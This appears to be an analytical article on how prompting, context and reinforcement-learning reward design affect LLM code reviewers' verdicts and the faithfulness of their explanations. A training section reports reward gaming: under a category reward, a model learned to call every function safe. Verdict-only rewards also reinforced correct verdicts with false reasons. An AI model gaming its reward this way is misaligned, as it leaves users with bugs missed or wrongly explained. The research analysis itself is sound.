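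Models sometimes give a verdict and then contradict it in the explanation. Gemma approved a module that was supposed to compute XNOR, then worked through its logic and concluded, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR." Across all 12 models, 15 explanations ended by contradicting the verdict in this way, and all 15 verdicts were right once the reason came first. But these cases account for only a small part of the improvement. The three models together judged 90 more modules correctly with the trace first, so in most of the corrected cases the original explanation had supported the wrong verdict.

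Mahmud chose these three models because they had gained the most from the combined change. For the other nine, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 4.8. Several of the nine already reason at length before they answer, so the order of the fields matters less for them. Reasoning first is also of little use to a model that reasons badly. Llama 3.3 70B does not already reason at length, yet it gained only 0.9 points. It rejected fewer correct modules but missed 36% of the bugs, up from 26%.

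The experiment scored only verdicts, and Mahmud audited only the explanations from the standard order. Still, the published counts limit how much the explanations of real bugs can have improved, since a model can't correctly explain a bug it doesn't report:

| Model | Real defect named, verdict first | Buggy modules flagged, trace first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 103 of 114 | at most 104 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 103 of 114 | at most 98 |
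| Gemma 4 31B | 107 of 114 | at most 110 |

With reasoning first, GPT-4.1 mini must have correctly explained at least five fewer bugs than before, and the other two models can have gained at most one and three correct explanations. Reasoning first helped on the correct modules, where GPT-4.1 made 22 false rejections instead of 67. A false rejection normally comes with a description of a defect that isn't there, so this removed many wrong explanations, but it added few right ones, if any. These models had little room to improve on real bugs, so the result might differ for vulnerabilities.

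Sampling several answers did not improve accuracy. Mahmud sampled five answers per module from each of three models and took the majority verdict, which changed accuracy by −1.3 to 0 points. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so a model that misread a module usually misread it every time.

### Asking for an explanation

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen asked models to give a verdict and then explain it, and the verdicts of some models became much worse. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and repair the code. Asking for an explanation added about 53 false rejections, while the number of buggy solutions accepted fell from 4 of 164 to none.

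Asking for an explanation can change the verdict, even though the explanation comes after it, because the model reads the request before it answers. A request to justify the verdict may suggest that the code contains an error. The full prompt goes further, because it asks for an explanation and a repair only if the answer is no.

Mahmud's instruction to trace the logic after the verdict had a much smaller effect, an average loss of about one point. This is compatible with Jin and Chen's result, because they compared an explanation with no explanation. Every version of Mahmud's prompt asks for some kind of reason, so Mahmud was comparing a long explanation with a short one.

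The effect also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B reacted like GPT-4o, and its false rejections on HumanEval rose from 57% to 87%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rose from 26% to 34%, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1 fell slightly. Adding the repair step also changed how often explanations failed to support their own verdicts. Across the three benchmarks, such cases rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o and fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini.

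Jin and Chen could not test whether the request produces better reasons, because the yes-or-no prompt produces none. Lu and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing a simple request for a verdict and an explanation with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, using 57 vulnerable functions from SVEN and 57 corrected ones. The number of correctly explained vulnerabilities, calculated from the published percentages, rose from 31 to 44 for Qwen3-8B and from 40 to 41 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 24 to 19 for a small Llama model from Nvidia's Nemotron series. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore produce more correct explanations as well as better verdicts, but the increase in correct explanations was clear for only one of the three models.

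### Naming the category of the fault

On Lu and colleagues' main test set, naming the CWE category in the prompt lowered the share of correct verdicts that had a wrong explanation from 34.6% to 26.1%. The hint improved the explanations more than the verdicts. Across the ten models, the number of correct verdicts rose by 50, or 4%, while the number of those with an acceptable explanation rose by 137, from 766 to 903, or 18%.

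But once the hint mentions a use-after-free, the model no longer has to choose between dozens of possible faults, and it has less reason to report any others. A developer reviewing new code usually doesn't know the category of fault. A conventional analysis tool could supply one, since its warnings normally name the kind of fault suspected, but the hint would then sometimes be wrong, and Lu and colleagues did not test wrong hints.

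On the SVEN functions, the hint didn't always produce more correct explanations. With the simple prompt, naming the category reduced the number of correctly explained vulnerabilities from 40 to 35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 31 to 24 for Qwen3-8B. False alarms also fell, from 18 to 12 for Claude and from 27 to 2 for Qwen. Both models apparently became more cautious when the question was narrower. With step-by-step reasoning, the hint slightly increased Claude's correct explanations, from 41 to 43.

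### Reading more of the project

Models can't explain some vulnerabilities correctly without seeing more code. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, in which a Linux driver uses the result of the function devm_kasprintf without checking it. That function can return a null pointer if memory runs out, but this is visible only in its implementation and the functions it calls. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently called the driver's function safe until it was given that code, and then it identified the missing check.

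With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 explained 36 vulnerabilities correctly instead of 23, but its lucky hit rate also rose because its total detections grew even faster than its correct explanations. The table separates the net additions from the original detections.

| Model | Added detections | Correctly explained | Lucky hits | Lucky hit rate of the additions | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
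| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 13 | 28 | 68% | 41% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 55% | 26% | 32% |

The overall rate of lucky hits covers both old and new detections, so it rises whenever the new ones have a higher rate than the old ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, about two in three new detections were lucky hits. A security team that wants to find as many faults as possible would still prefer the version with exploration, because it explains 13 more faults correctly. A developer who has to act on each alarm might not, because a smaller share of its explanations are correct.

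DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't do better when it explored for longer, either. It used an average of 1.7 million tokens on the vulnerabilities it missed and 1.2 million on those it found. Sun and Meng conclude that the models lack reasoning ability more than information. The token counts are weak evidence for this, because hard cases both take longer and fail more often. They don't show whether stopping earlier or continuing for longer would have changed the result on the same case.

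Lu and colleagues tested another form of context by adding the three most similar functions from their training data to the prompt, with the root cause of each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the category named in the prompt, this reduced false alarms from 22 to 13 but left the number of correctly explained vulnerabilities at 43. For Qwen3-8B with the plain prompt, the number of correctly explained vulnerabilities fell from 44 to 39.

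### What a reward for the verdict teaches

Prompts and context leave the model itself unchanged. Training can change it, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The strength of the push is

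advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model writes eight answers about a vulnerable function. Two name the true cause, three call the function vulnerable without identifying the true cause, and three call it safe. The table compares two reward schemes, one that gives +1 for a correct verdict and one that gives +1 only for the correct root cause. All other answers receive −1 under either scheme.

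| Answers | Advantage when the verdict earns the reward | Advantage when the cause earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with the true cause | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| 3 lucky hits | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 3 "safe" verdicts | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If training rewards only the verdict, it reinforces a correct verdict as much when the explanation is false as when it is true. The model's explanations can therefore get worse while its rewards rise.

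Li, Yu and colleagues observed a related failure. They first trained Qwen3-4B on sample explanations and then applied GRPO with a reward for the verdict alone, which left the model worse than before the GRPO stage. Rewarding the correct CWE category made it worse still, because the model learned to call everything safe.

Suppose a model can't distinguish a vulnerable function from its corrected version and names the right category with probability p. If it flags both, its average reward is p − 1, which is negative unless p = 1. If it calls both safe, it is right about one and wrong about the other, so its average reward is zero. Calling everything safe is therefore the better strategy. Rewarding the model for finding the root cause carries the same risk, since that is also harder than saying "safe".

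Their remedy, VULPO, combines several rewards:

reward = 0.4 × outcome + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × cause

The outcome term is +1 or −1. The other two terms, each between 0 and 1, count only if the outcome is right. A language model given the CVE description and the fix assigns all three scores. To keep the model being trained from calling everything safe, the method gives more weight to vulnerable functions than to corrected ones, and more to questions that the model usually gets wrong.

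The trained model judged 22.6% of pairs correctly, about three times as many as the untrained Qwen3-4B. A pair counted as correct only if the model identified the documented vulnerability in the old version and did not report it in the new one. On several measures, the trained model also did better than DeepSeek-R1, which had written its sample explanations. Given eight attempts at each pair, it succeeded at least once on 53.9% of pairs, so it often failed to repeat its successes.

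The same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, awarded the rewards and graded the test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what this grader accepts. Li and colleagues set out to check this with other graders. *From SFT to RL* also found that rewarding the verdict misleads training and that rewarding the root cause works better, but that paper comes largely from the same team, so it is not independent confirmation.

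Even a perfect reward for the root cause would only make explanations true more often, not necessarily faithful.

### Sample explanations written with the answer in view

Before reinforcement learning, researchers usually train a model on sample explanations written by a stronger model. The stronger model often fails to find the fault, so many teams show it the answer and ask for an explanation that leads to it. *From SFT to RL* compared this shortcut with a stricter method. In the stricter method, DeepSeek-R1 saw only the code and wrote eight answers, and a grader kept those with the correct root cause.

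The model trained on the stricter samples judged three times as many pairs correctly as the other model. The other model cited CVE numbers and vulnerability types that had no basis in the code it was judging. It learned to do this from its training examples, which the teacher had written with access to that information. Training on only the teacher's final answers improved its result by 37%, but it still did much worse than the model trained on the stricter samples. The wording of the explanations may not account for the whole difference, because the two sets of samples also covered different functions. The stricter method drops any function that the teacher never gets right.

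*R2Vul* (2025) trains small models to prefer valid explanations to flawed ones. For each function, a stronger model writes a valid explanation that fits the true label and a flawed one that fits the opposite label. The flawed explanation of a vulnerable function therefore argues that the function is safe, so a model can learn to prefer the valid one just by getting the verdict right. The training lacks pairs that give a true and a false cause for the same correct verdict. Such pairs would teach the model to avoid reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason.

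### Reasoning as a graph

Lu and colleagues' own method, DAGVUL, changes both the reward and the form of the explanation. The model writes its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps linked by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. The graph has three kinds of step. Source steps may state only facts found in the code. Intermediate steps draw inferences and must cite the earlier steps they rely on. Final steps conclude either that a vulnerability exists or that a safeguard prevents it.

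For get_conn_text, the source steps could be that strncpy copies from a path field and that its limit is the size of the destination. An intermediate step would cite both to show that the limit doesn't protect a source shorter than the destination. The final step would be the conclusion that the call can read past the end of the path.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 8,157 sample graphs, and it knew the true causes when it produced the reasoning behind them. This is the shortcut that *From SFT to RL* found harmful. Lu and colleagues tried to limit the damage by discarding reasoning that used the wording of the reference or resembled it too closely. After training on these graphs, the model went through GRPO on 2,178 shorter samples with a reward in two parts:

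reward = w₁ × complete graph + w₂ × correct conclusion

The reward has two parts. A program awards the first if every path from a source step leads to a final step, and DeepSeek-R1 awards the second if the conclusion agrees with the reference. Neither part tests whether the source steps are true of the code, which Hu and colleagues' auditor does try to check. A complete graph could start from a false claim about sprintf and still earn the first part.

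The test used the 114 SVEN functions. These are some of the results, with the counts again calculated from the published percentages:

| Model and method | Correctly explained, of 57 vulnerable | False alarms, of 57 corrected | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, step by step | 44 | 33 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on ordinary explanations | 49 | 46 | 64% |
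| Qwen3-8B, trained on contrasts as in *R2Vul* | 47 | 47 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAGVUL | 33 | 3 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for a graph | 44 | 17 | 75% |
| **Category named** | | | |
| Llama Nemotron 8B, untrained, step by step | 31 | 32 | 52% |
| Llama Nemotron 8B, trained on ordinary explanations | 43 | 33 | 65% |
| Llama Nemotron 8B, DAGVUL | 43 | 9 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with similar functions | 43 | 13 | 76% |

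The training on ordinary explanations follows the method of VulnLLM-R, another specialised model from 2025. After it, both small models named more true causes but still raised many false alarms. DAGVUL does better only because it removes those false alarms. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-8B explained 11 fewer vulnerabilities correctly after DAGVUL than before any training.

The improvement is still useful. A model that flags 46 of 57 corrected functions will sometimes name the true cause without being able to tell whether it is still present. The DAGVUL model raised only three false alarms, so a developer could take nearly all of its reports seriously. But someone trying to find and understand as many vulnerabilities as possible would do better with the untrained model.

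### Is the comparison with Claude fair?

The paper's abstract compares DAGVUL's 78.9% with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both systems correctly explained 43 of the 57 vulnerabilities, so the whole difference is four false alarms. With so few functions, this gap could easily be chance.

The comparison also uses the setting that favours DAGVUL, in which the category is named and DAGVUL's better model beats Claude with the best of its four prompts. Developers usually don't have the category, and without it Claude leads by 75% to 71% and explains 44 vulnerabilities correctly, compared with DAGVUL's 33.

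DAGVUL was trained on thousands of examples covering the same nine kinds of fault as the test. Lu and colleagues removed 303 of the original 417 test functions because they came from the same commits as the training data, but the test could still include other code from the same projects. Claude received no special training, although it was given three similar functions with their causes from the same collection. The comparison is reasonable for a company that wants to run a small model on its own computers, because the company could train its model too. But it is weak evidence that the small model reasons about vulnerabilities as well as Claude does.

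Some DAGVUL scores also cover only part of the test set. Qwen3-8B's score of 77.5% with the category named is consistent with only about 76 graded answers. Lu and colleagues exclude answers that contain no readable conclusion, so a model that fails to finish its graph for a hard function might not be marked wrong.

The Llama results with the category named show most clearly what each part of the method contributes. After training on sample graphs alone, the model had a reasoning F1 of 68%. GRPO raised this to 71% with only the reward for a complete graph, to 73% with only the reward for the correct conclusion, and to 79% with both. With ordinary prose instead of graphs and the same reward for the correct cause, GRPO reached 64%. This suggests that the graph format helps, but Lu and colleagues do not describe first training the prose version on sample explanations, and Li, Yu and colleagues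 found that GRPO works much worse without that step.
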